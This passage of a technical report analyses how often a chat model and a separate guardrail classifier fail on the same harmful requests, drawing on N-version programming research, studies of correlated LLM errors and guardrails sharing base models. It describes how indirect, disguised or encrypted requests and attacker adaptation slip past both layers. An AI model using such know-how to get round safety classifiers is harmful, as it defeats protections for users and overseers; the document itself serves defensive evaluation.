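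The integrator can apply a different k to each supplier's rate, because the suppliers may have tested on different mixes. With k = 3 for both, the rates of 4% and 5% become 12% and 15%, so the leak rate is at most 12%. If the 97.5% upper limits are used instead of the rates themselves, the leak rate is at most 16.2%. If the guardrail's test matched the bank's traffic exactly, its k would be 1 and the leak rate would be at most 5%, apart from sampling error. The guardrail's rate would then give the lower limit, even though it is the higher of the two attested rates.

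An integrator could estimate k by comparing the types of attack in its logs with the breakdown in the supplier's test report. But attempts that neither component recognizes as harmful won't be labeled that way in the logs, and their share matters most.

No finite k is defensible if attackers can use a method that the test left out, because that method's share of the test is zero and any multiple of zero is still zero. The integrator can allow for a small share of untested methods by assuming that every attempt using them succeeds. For a tested jailbreak rate of 4%, if untested methods make up at most 2% of harmful attempts and k = 3 holds for the rest, the model's deployed jailbreak rate is at most 14% (3 × 4% + 2%). But attackers choose their methods, and once they learn that one works, they can use it exclusively. At the same tested rate, the limit reaches 100% at k = 25, which could happen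 if attackers used only a method that made up 1/25 of the test or less.

Li gives an extreme case of a mismatch. Each traffic classifier returned a set of possible labels, calibrated to usually include the right one. When Li ran the classifiers on traffic from a different dataset, the sets never included the right label in any of the 12 tests. In some of these tests, the classifier's single best guess was still right up to 78% of the time, so the failure was hard to detect from ordinary accuracy.

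Srivastava treats results about misuse as valid only for the effort and version tested, because attackers respond to the system and its controls. Bhardwaj and colleagues also don't extend their reliability guarantees to a new mix of tasks or an upgraded model. If the integrator can't defend a value of k, it should state its limit only for the attack families in the test.

### Is the limit too pessimistic?

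This limit assumes that the guardrail misses everything the model lets through, which nobody installing a guardrail expects. It may be correct and still not help anyone choose between systems. Bhardwaj and colleagues complain that dropping the independence assumption gives a number that is "right and useless". Rüschendorf describes a similar problem in finance, where the range of possible total losses for a well-known dataset of eight operational risks was too wide to use. Results like this led researchers to look for extra information that would narrow such ranges.

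The objection is stronger in those cases than it is for leaks. Bhardwaj and colleagues wanted a guaranteed success rate for a chain of agents, and for four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, that rate is zero. The upper limit on the leak rate, however, is never higher than the leak rate of the strongest layer alone. If 4% is a useful figure for the model by itself, it is still useful after the integrator adds a guardrail.

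The limit would be a poor estimate of the actual leak rate. A bank that took 4% as the expected leak rate might remove a guardrail that was stopping most harmful answers. The same evidence is also consistent with a leak rate of zero, so it supports neither removing the guardrail nor claiming that it works.

Srivastava's R-BED rule is to use the Fréchet range for two controls unless someone has demonstrated independence, and to treat controls as possibly correlated until a test with both degraded shows otherwise. Srivastava acknowledges that the limits are wide and that nobody has tested whether the framework as a whole improves decisions. The limits are a theorem, however, and this default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to claim a leak rate below the upper limit. That seems right, since the suppliers and the integrator can run further tests, and the people exposed to the leaks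 usually can't.

R-BED also requires the integrator to set its tolerance before testing and to compare it with the upper confidence limit instead of the observed rate. A bank that tolerates a leak rate of 6% could accept the 5.41% limit without any evidence about overlap, provided that the tests match its traffic. At a tolerance of 5%, the claim would remain unresolved, even though the observed jailbreak rate is 4%. A larger test could settle it, since 80 jailbreaks in 2,000 attempts would give a limit of 4.95%. At a tolerance of 1%, more separate testing of the same two components would not help unless one of them turned out to fail less than 1% of the time. Otherwise, the bank would need either evidence about how the failures overlap, which can lower the limit, or a test of both components on the same attempts.

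## Why separately built components fail on the same inputs

The bank's model and guardrail could come from companies that share no staff, code or training data, and the leak rate could still be well above the product estimate. This can happen if some harmful requests are harder than others for both components. Reliability researchers worked this out in the 1980s, when they asked whether separate teams writing the same program would make different mistakes.

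### An example with two kinds of request

Suppose 70% of harmful attempts on the bank's assistant are blunt requests and 30% are indirect ones that hide their purpose. The model complies with 1% of the blunt requests and 11% of the indirect ones, and the classifier misses 2% and 12% respectively. Within each kind, the two failures are independent, so multiplying their rates correctly gives the rate at which both fail.

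| Per 100,000 harmful attempts | Attempts | Model complies | Classifier misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 70,000 | 700 | 1,400 | 14 |
| Indirect | 30,000 | 3,300 | 3,600 | 396 |
| All | 100,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 410 |

The totals match the attested error rates of 4% for the model and 5% for the classifier, but the leak rate is 0.41%, about twice the product estimate of 0.2%, even though the correlation φ between the failures is only about 0.05. The components share nothing, and neither failure causes the other. Indirect requests make up only 30% of all attempts but 82.5% of those the model complies with. The requests that get past the model are therefore much harder for the classifier than the mix behind its 5% rate, and it misses 10.25% of them.

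### The general formula

The same reasoning works for any number of groups, down to single requests. Let A(x) be the chance that the model complies with request x, and B(x) the chance that the classifier misses it. These are the difficulties of x for the two components. If the failures are independent on each given request, both occur on x with probability A(x) × B(x), and the leak rate is the average of this over all harmful requests:

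leak rate = mean(A × B)

The covariance of A and B is the average product of their distances from their own means. Multiplying out the brackets gives:

cov(A, B) = mean[(A − mean(A)) × (B − mean(B))] = mean(A × B) − mean(A) × mean(B)

Rearranging:

leak rate = mean(A) × mean(B) + cov(A, B)

The two means are the jailbreak rate and the miss rate, so the first term is the product estimate. The covariance is positive if requests that are unusually hard for one component tend to be unusually hard for the other. In the example, both components' failure rates are 3 percentage points below their averages on blunt requests and 7 points above them on indirect ones. The covariance is therefore 0.7 × 3% × 3% + 0.3 × 7% × 7%, or 0.21%, which accounts for the whole gap.

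Many guardrail classifiers read only the request and always give the same text the same verdict. For these, B(x) is either 0 or 1, so the chance that both components fail on x is either zero or A(x). The formula then holds exactly, without a separate assumption that the components fail independently on each given request. The covariance measures how far the same requests are hard for both components, whatever the reason, so it would also include the effect of weaknesses inherited from a common base model.

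If the integrator knows failure rates only for broad groups of requests, the two components' failures may overlap further within each group. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) split the covariance into a part between groups and a part within them, and they expect the within-group part to be positive in most cases too. Suppose half the indirect requests are fairly easy (the model complies with 2% and the classifier misses 4%) and the other half are hard (the model complies with 20% and the classifier misses 20%). The averages for indirect requests are still 11% and 12%, but the overall leak rate rises from 0.41% to 0.63%.

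### Components built in the same way

The formula comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a population of programmers who could each have written the program. They defined the difficulty of an input as the share of this population whose programs would fail on it.

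Two programs drawn at random from one population have the same difficulty function, so A = B and the covariance becomes a variance:

chance that both fail = mean(A)² + variance(A)

The variance in difficulty across inputs is never negative, and it is zero only if all the inputs that occur in use are equally hard. Two teams that never communicate should therefore produce programs that fail together more often than the product of their failure rates. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

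The gap is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs. No program fails on the first, which accounts for 99% of use, while between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each of the other four. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and two randomly chosen programs both fail 0.37% of the time, which is 110 times the product of their individual failure rates. The second program prevents only about a third of the first one's failures.

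Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a majority vote would need to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, given programs that fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average. Five would be enough if failures were independent, but it would take seventeen with the spread of difficulty they considered reasonable. They had to assume that spread because nobody had yet measured one.

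### Components built in different ways

A chat model and a guardrail classifier come from different development processes, so a request can be hard for one and easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extended the theory to components built by different processes. Each process has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions can be positive, zero or negative.

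The table pairs the model from the example with each of three classifiers. All three classifiers miss 5% of harmful attempts overall, so their suppliers could truthfully attest the same rate.

| Misses on blunt requests | Misses on indirect requests | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 0.41% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.20% |
| 6.5% | 1.5% | 0.095% |

The product is correct in the second row because the two kinds of request are equally hard for that classifier, though not for the model. In the third row, the classifier is strong where the model is weak, and the leak rate is less than half the product.

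Negative covariance is possible, but there is little evidence that it is common. Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations between difficulties from two experiments and found one positive and one negative. Littlewood and colleagues describe the negative case as rather contrived, and note that finding it took 13 programs of one kind and 29 of another. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

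Positive covariance seems the better guess for the failures of a model and a guardrail, because both have to recognize harm and a request that hides its purpose hides it from both. Difficulty seems to explain part of the overlap between AI safeguards' failures, although Alotaibi and Ahmed and Yang find that how much it explains depends on the model under attack and on how one measures difficulty.

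An integrator can still try to get closer to the third row. Littlewood and colleagues advise engineers to pick a second method that is as good as the first on average but strongest on the inputs where the first is weak. They add that engineers seldom know which inputs those are. The breakdown by attack type that the integrator requests from both suppliers would indicate them at least roughly.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

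*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to check radar data against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, were told not to discuss the project, and produced 27 programs, 9 in Virginia and 18 in Irvine.

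Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program because a common set might have removed the mistakes the programs shared. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program they trusted. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 output values was wrong.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, to calculate how often two or more should fail on the same input by chance:

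- chance that none fails: P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)
- chance that exactly one fails: P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]
- chance that two or more fail: 1 − P₀ − P₁

If the programs failed independently, a million inputs would produce about 127 coincident failures, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reworks the data. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at their chosen significance level.

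The published counts also show how much pairs can differ. Each pair below has one program from each university, and the expected numbers are based on multiplying the two programs' failure rates.

| Programs | Failures of each | Expected together | Observed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 |

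The first pair's failures are close to independent. The second pair failed together about 150 times as often as the product of their failure rates predicts, although φ is only 0.22. The third pair, programs 7 and 12, was written by two people on opposite sides of the United States, yet it is at the Fréchet limit, the highest joint failure rate that the individual rates allow. Program 12 failed on every input that program 7 failed on, so it would have been no use as a backup.

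In Knight and Leveson's first analysis, about half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For one condition, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 inputs where the second failed. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the task were hardest, as the difficulty model would predict.

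Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three of the programs were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some of these trios were less reliable than some single programs.

### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming, and three former students criticized the experiment. Nearly five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the objections one by one.

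The critics argued that the students had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. They said a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study of six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. Many of the coincident failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in very different parts of the programs. They found no sign in the published papers that the UCLA group had tested for independence. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, which was lower than any rate published for a UCLA experiment. A later NASA study, which used 20 programs and a method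 closely related to UCLA's, also rejected independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in that study.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence. They limited their conclusion to one application and said that N-version programming may still be worth using. Their critics could be right that a stricter process reduces the overlap in failures, but Knight and Leveson knew of no controlled experiment that had tested this.

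In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the failures came from two of the specification's 15 conditions. Many programs calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which can be different. Taking the majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. However, the models behind these agents have overlapping training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the task's difficulty from the effect of what the agents have in common.

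Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, 71.8% did. The increase may be because harder inputs make programs more likely to fail together, but there were also about twice as many edge-case tests per problem, which makes a correlation easier to detect. Because failures were correlated within both groups, separating easy inputs from hard ones does not make the remaining failures independent. Majority voting achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

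### Where the analogy ends

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. This is reasonable for radar echoes, which do not depend on a program's weaknesses, but attackers can shift towards the kinds of input that get through. The table shows the effect of such a shift in the two-group example, with both components unchanged.

| Share of indirect requests | Jailbreak rate | Miss rate | Product | Leak rate |
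|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 3% | 0.06% | 0.15% |
| 30% | 4% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.41% |
| 100% | 11% | 12% | 1.32% | 1.32% |

If attackers send only indirect requests, difficulty no longer varies in this example, so the covariance is zero and multiplying the two error rates gives the exact leak rate. But that leak rate is more than three times what it was with the original mix of requests. A value of φ measured on one mix therefore doesn't apply to another, and a fall in φ doesn't mean the system has become safer.

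Like the formula with φ, this formula applies only when both components receive the same input, but Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that an attacker may write a new prompt for each defence. Attacking the model and the classifier separately, with different prompts, shows which harmful topics an attacker can get past each, but not how often a single prompt gets past both.

Another difference is that Eckhardt and Lee's result describes an average over all the programs a population might write, while an integrator has one particular model and one particular classifier. The formula still holds for that pair, using its own failure chances, but the covariance can now be negative. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs can fail on completely different inputs even if the average pair does not. The theory gives a reason to expect overlap before testing, but it can't be used to calculate how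 much overlap the bank's system has.

The models describe components at a single moment. Popov and Littlewood's *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (2004) calls them "essentially static" and considers what happens as developers fix faults, which can make each program more reliable but the programs less diverse. Suppliers of models and guardrails also keep fixing known weaknesses, and they may work from the same published attacks. If both suppliers in the two-group example eliminated every failure on blunt requests, the jailbreak rate would fall to 3.3% and the miss rate to 3.6%, cutting their product from 0.20% to 0.12%. The leak rate would fall only from 0.41% to 0.40%, because almost all the leaks came from indirect requests.

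## When the classifier shares a base model with the generator

Components that have nothing in common can still fail on the same requests, because some requests are harder than others. Many guardrails, however, have much in common with the models they guard. Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so guardrail developers usually fine-tune an existing pretrained network, training it further on text labelled safe or unsafe. Integrators often use chat models made from the same networks, so a model and a guardrail from different companies can share a base model.

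### Degrees of sharing

A detector can share all, some or none of the generator's weights. One detector that depends closely on the generator is a probe, a very small classifier whose input is the generator's activations (the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a text).

| Detector | What it shares with the generator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The generator itself, prompted as a judge | All its weights | A chat model that first answers the question "Is this request harmful?" |
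| A probe on the generator's activations | The computation behind the answer | A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| A classifier fine-tuned from the generator's base model | Pretraining | Llama Guard 3 8B guarding a chat model made from Llama 3.1 |
| A classifier made from another model by the same developer | Probably much of the data and many of the methods | A classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
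| A classifier made from an unrelated model | Public web text, perhaps public safety datasets | WildGuard, made from Mistral 7B, guarding a Gemma model |
| A fixed rule | No training | A list of forbidden phrases |

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the two Claude examples, which Anthropic runs together in one system.

Model cards and research papers name the base models of many open guardrails. Meta builds its Llama Guard models from the networks of its Llama chat models. Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama-Guard-3-1B* lists Llama 3.2 1B as the base of the smallest Llama Guard 3, and *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) lists Llama 3.1 as the base of the 8-billion-parameter version. According to NVIDIA's model card *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025), Llama Guard 4 is a pruned Llama 4 Scout, meaning Meta removed parts of the larger network. Meta recommends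 Llama Guard 4 for use with Llama 4 models in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, so an integrator who follows that advice will have a guardrail and a generator with a common ancestor.

Google's ShieldGemma is built on Gemma 2, according to *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026). Qwen3Guard 8B is probably built on Qwen3, as its name suggests. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a paper on guardrails for AI companions, lists Qwen3's chat template (the format in which a model receives a conversation) as Qwen3Guard's native template.

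Classifiers can share a base model without their names showing it. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, and MD-Judge are both fine-tuned from Mistral 7B, so an integrator who stacks them for variety gets two versions of one network. Smaller detectors are less likely to be built on a chat model. Meta's Prompt Guard 86M, for example, is built on mDeBERTa, a multilingual text encoder (*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, 2025).

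### How blind spots pass on

The most obvious way a shared base model can cause shared failures is through pretraining. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that developers fine-tuned the widely used open guardrails on about 10,000 to 87,000 examples. These datasets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, so a guardrail has little chance to learn a language or subject that was scarce in its base model's pretraining data. If that data contained almost no Somali, both the chat model and the guardrail made from the same base may fail to recognize a harmful request in Somali. Safety training can narrow the coverage further. For example, Meta trained Llama Guard 3 for moderation in eight languages, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*.

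However, a model can fail in a language for reasons that other models built on the same base don't share. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that in languages with little training text, models often represent a request as harmful but don't refuse it. Its method uses a classifier to detect harmful requests and then adjusts the model's activations to make it refuse. Most of Qwen's remaining failures were requests that the classifier had flagged but the model still answered. Most of Gemma's were requests that the classifier had missed, and a different threshold would have caught most of those. A guardrail classifier built on the same base model could therefore catch many requests that the chat model fails to refuse, if the base model represents them as harmful.

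Subject matter can be a bigger problem for a bank. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models are generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harm such as violence. A guardrail built from any of these models may start out weak on the requests a bank's customers are most likely to make.

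A chat model and a guardrail can also fail together because they share an internal representation of harm. If both start from the same network, their developers train one to refuse and the other to flag using the same internal patterns, so a request that doesn't produce those patterns may get past both. Karne finds that models and guardrails of different origins all treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, which suggests that this kind of shared failure doesn't require a shared base model.

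Safety data can also cause components with different base models to fail together. Guardrail developers often use safety-trained chat models to write the answers in their training sets. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) points out that answers containing refusal phrases in these sets almost always have the label "harmless", so a guardrail can learn that an apology signals safety. The paper found this shortcut in guardrails from six families, though its strength varied. A harmful answer that opens with a polite refusal might therefore get past several guardrails, even if their developers never worked together.

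Sharing harm categories has a similar effect. Llama Guard 3 1B uses a list of 13 hazards from the industry group MLCommons, and a second supplier that trains on the same list will leave out the same harms. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows how much such omissions can matter. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 15% of a curated set of violations but 46% of attacks from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an AI agent reads. Its false positive rates were similar, at 9% and 10%. If the model's supplier used the same categories for refusal training, the model would probably be weak against these attacks too.

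### An experiment that varied the sharing

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on sharing, varying how much two AI agents had in common. In each of 18,000 missions, one agent handed a retail or financial task to another, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Fixed code, not a model, decided whether each agent had met its requirements. The first agent was always Mistral Small 24B. The second was another copy of it, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a Google model, each used in 6,000 missions.

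| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, if independent | Both failed | Second's failure rate when the first failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 92% |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B (other vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 87% |

These results show that a second copy of a model may add little as a backup, since it failed on 92% of the missions on which the first copy had failed. Gemma did only slightly better, failing on 87%. An integrator can't use these percentages for a guardrail, because the agents were doing business tasks, nobody attacked them, and neither had to refuse or flag anything.

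Ministral did worst by this measure, mainly because it is a weaker model that fails more often in general. Similarly, an integrator who replaces a good guardrail with a weaker one less closely related to the generator could see more leaks, even if the failures become less closely associated.

Bhardwaj and colleagues used the odds ratio to separate association from quality. It is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded, and it equals 1 if the failures are independent. The odds ratio was about 784 for two copies of one model, 131 when Ministral replaced one copy, and 107 when Gemma did. Changing the model weakened the association considerably, but the difference between the two replacements could be due to chance.

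In a handoff, the first agent's bad output can cause the second to fail, so the overlap in their failures might have little to do with shared weaknesses. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also tested two arrangements in which the agents worked separately. Changing the model weakened the association in both. Also changing the vendor made a further significant difference to the odds ratio in only one, and other measures of overlap didn't confirm that difference. In one arrangement, two of the three workers ran Mistral Small throughout, and their overlap stayed the same whichever model the third ran. This makes it unlikely that some other change between the tests weakened the association.

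An odds ratio and the bank's error rates together determine the leak rate. With a jailbreak rate of 4% and a miss rate of 5%, an odds ratio of 784 would give a leak rate of 3.7%, and one of 107 would give 2.8%. There is no evidence that the bank's components are this closely associated. But a change of model can remove most of the association, as measured by the odds ratio, and still leave a leak rate 14 times the product estimate.

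The vendor result is weaker evidence than the model result because it is based on one model from each vendor, and the two models differ in size and quality. It still means that using a different supplier is a poor substitute for evidence that the failures are independent.

### Errors across hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied many more models, though they could only observe the models as developers had made them. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer on average 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on HELM. Random wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time, respectively.

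In the Hugging Face data, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement and a shared architecture with 7.6 points more. Models with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time, so a shared developer or architecture accounts for only a small part of the agreement. Agreement also rose with accuracy on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models. A shared developer was associated with only 2.2 points more agreement there.

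These percentages can't be converted into φ because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. A classifier that misses a harmful request can give only one wrong verdict, so the integrator needs to know how often both components fail, not whether they fail in the same way.

Other studies mostly agree that capable models share errors even when they come from different providers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), language models judged which of two answers was better. The correlation between their errors was 0.42 for leading models from different providers, 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, and only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. If guardrails follow this pattern, a small open classifier would share fewer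 errors with a leading model than another leading model would, but it might also catch less.

Other kinds of task give similar results:

- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities. Their average errors on each question had correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 by the more robust measures, and models from one family were not distinguishably more correlated than others.
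- *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 3.3% of 480 questions, far more than their pairwise correlations predicted. The gap remained with only one model per provider, which matters for an integrator who stacks three or more layers.
- In an exploratory check, Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that GPT models and two of three Claude models confidently gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

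Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared failures from how models write. They joined two models' answers to the same open-ended prompt and measured how well the combined text compressed, since it compresses better when the answers share patterns. After correcting for how often each character occurs, they compared 703 pairs of models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance.

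A classifier that reads answers may also be too lenient towards models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that found such favouritism in judgments of quality, though part of it may have arisen because the favoured answers were better. Two safety studies found little sign of it. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests responses on child safety, found no strong tendency for judges to give lower failure rates to their own family. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a GPT model and a Gemini model judged simulated mental-health counselling. They agreed on 60% of the turns by a GPT counsellor and 62% of those by a Gemini counsellor. Favouritism by the GPT judge should have produced a clearer difference, but agreement was close to chance for most of the other counsellors, so this check could easily have missed a small bias.

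### The case for sharing

The main advantage of sharing is that it saves computation. A separate classifier has to process every text again, while a probe reuses numbers the generator has already computed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared the two on prompts about biological weapons. A probe, which by their illustrative figures adds about 0.1% to the generator's computation, did at least as well as a separate classifier that adds 2%. They also retrained only the generator's last layer as a classifier, which adds about 4% and roughly matched a separate classifier that adds 25%.

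A classifier that shares the generator's base model also inherits strengths from it. The retrained layer performed better on unfamiliar attacks than its results on familiar data suggested, apparently because it was built on the larger model. A small separate guardrail may be unable to decode a disguised request that the generator can decode. In *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, encrypted instructions reduced the guardrail YuFeng-XGuard 8B's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, to 35% on final responses. A probe avoids at least part of this problem because it reads the activations of the network that does the decoding.

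A probe can complement a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from human attempts to break Claude's safeguards. The scores of the probe and a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores also gave a lower attack success rate than using either alone. These results are a good reason to combine the two detectors, but they don't show whether the probe's misses coincide with the generator's failures to refuse, and that overlap determines the leak rate.

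Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* addresses that question more closely, reporting that the company's first classifiers, also made from its own models, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on Claude from 86% to 4.4%. They therefore missed only about 5% of the attacks that worked on Claude alone, so a shared developer doesn't rule out a low conditional miss rate. But the bank's model complies with only 4% of attacks, far fewer than Claude alone did, and a classifier may do worse on that 4%.

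Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's activations than its final answer. The earlier study of probes, however, warned that a probe might be less robust to direct attack because it is part of the model being attacked. Testers have since spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system that combines a probe with a Haiku classifier, and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. This result supports the combination but doesn't show how the probe would have done without the separate classifier.

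### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to change only a guardrail's base model and measure how the guardrail's misses overlap with a generator's failures to refuse. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* notes that comparisons of guardrails usually change several things at once, such as the base model, training data and fine-tuning method.

*CompanionSafe* comes closest on the guardrail's side. It compares three models as starting points for its guardrail, CompanionGuard, using the same training data and settings. Accuracy was 73.5% starting from Llama Guard 3 8B, 68.3% from Qwen3-8B and 67.0% from Qwen3Guard 8B. The choice of base model therefore affected the guardrail's accuracy, but the comparison didn't include overlap with any generator.

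Karne's data also allow a rough test with the guardrails fixed and the generator changed. Among requests that the generator refuses in blunt wording but answers in softer wording, Qwen3Guard missed 71% when the generator was Google's Gemma 4 and 62% when it was Qwen3-32B, which is from Qwen3Guard's own family. The other three guardrails' miss rates fell by only 3 or 4 points. If a shared family increased overlap, Qwen3Guard should have improved less than the others, but it improved more. This is weak evidence that the family doesn't matter, because it comes from a single related pair and the two generators answer different sets of requests.

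A better experiment would start with two base models and make a chat model and a guardrail from each, using the same data. After setting both guardrails to the same false positive rate, the researchers would measure the conditional miss rate in all four pairings:

effect of a shared base = average for the two related pairings − average for the two unrelated pairings

Every guardrail and chat model appears once in each average, so a generally weak guardrail would raise both averages equally. Any difference between them would come from the relationship between guardrail and chat model.

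### Finding shared ancestry in a bill of materials

Without that experiment, an integrator can't estimate φ from shared ancestry. It can still use the bills of materials to decide which pairings most need a joint test, and to challenge a supplier that offers a different brand name as proof of independence.

1. Trace each component back to its original pretrained network. A bill of materials may list only the last step. CompanionGuard comes from Llama Guard 3 8B, which comes from Llama 3.1, so an entry that stops at "Llama Guard" doesn't reveal the link to a chat model made from Llama 3.1.
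2. Compare parts as well as whole models. Llama Guard 4 has the same tokenizer and vision encoder as Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, according to Meta. Matching hashes for such files point to a common origin. Different hashes for the weights prove nothing, because fine-tuning changes them.
3. Compare the lists of training datasets. Karne trained probes for a Gemma model on WildGuardMix, a public dataset from the developers of WildGuard, so those probes and WildGuard have a connection that their base models don't show.
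4. Ask which models wrote or labelled the data. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* learned from the scores of a classifier made from Claude Sonnet 4, the same model whose activations it read.
5. Compare harm categories and languages, and list whatever neither component covers.
6. Check whether the detector reads the generator's activations. If it does, a new version of the generator changes the detector's input, and the attested miss rate no longer applies.
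7. If a supplier won't disclose a component's ancestry, compare behaviour. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. The compression method of Tieman and Markou needs only samples of ordinary writing, but a classifier that returns just "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't produce any. For such a guardrail, the integrator can run it alongside openly documented guardrails on the same prompts and see whose mistakes it repeats.

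## Measured overlap between refusals, classifiers and rules

Nobody has isolated the effect of a shared base model, but two studies have counted how often separate safeguards fail together for any reason. In September 2026, Karne compared a model's refusals with seven detectors, which is close to the bank's arrangement. A month later, Yang compared fixed rules with language-model judges that check an AI agent's actions. Both studies used fixed test cases, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed used an attacker that adapts.

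### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. In one example, about stealing from an elderly woman, the indirect version asks how a character in a story might quietly take advantage of a neighbour. The direct version asks how to take the woman's money without her noticing, and the blunt version demands a plan to rob her and get away with it.

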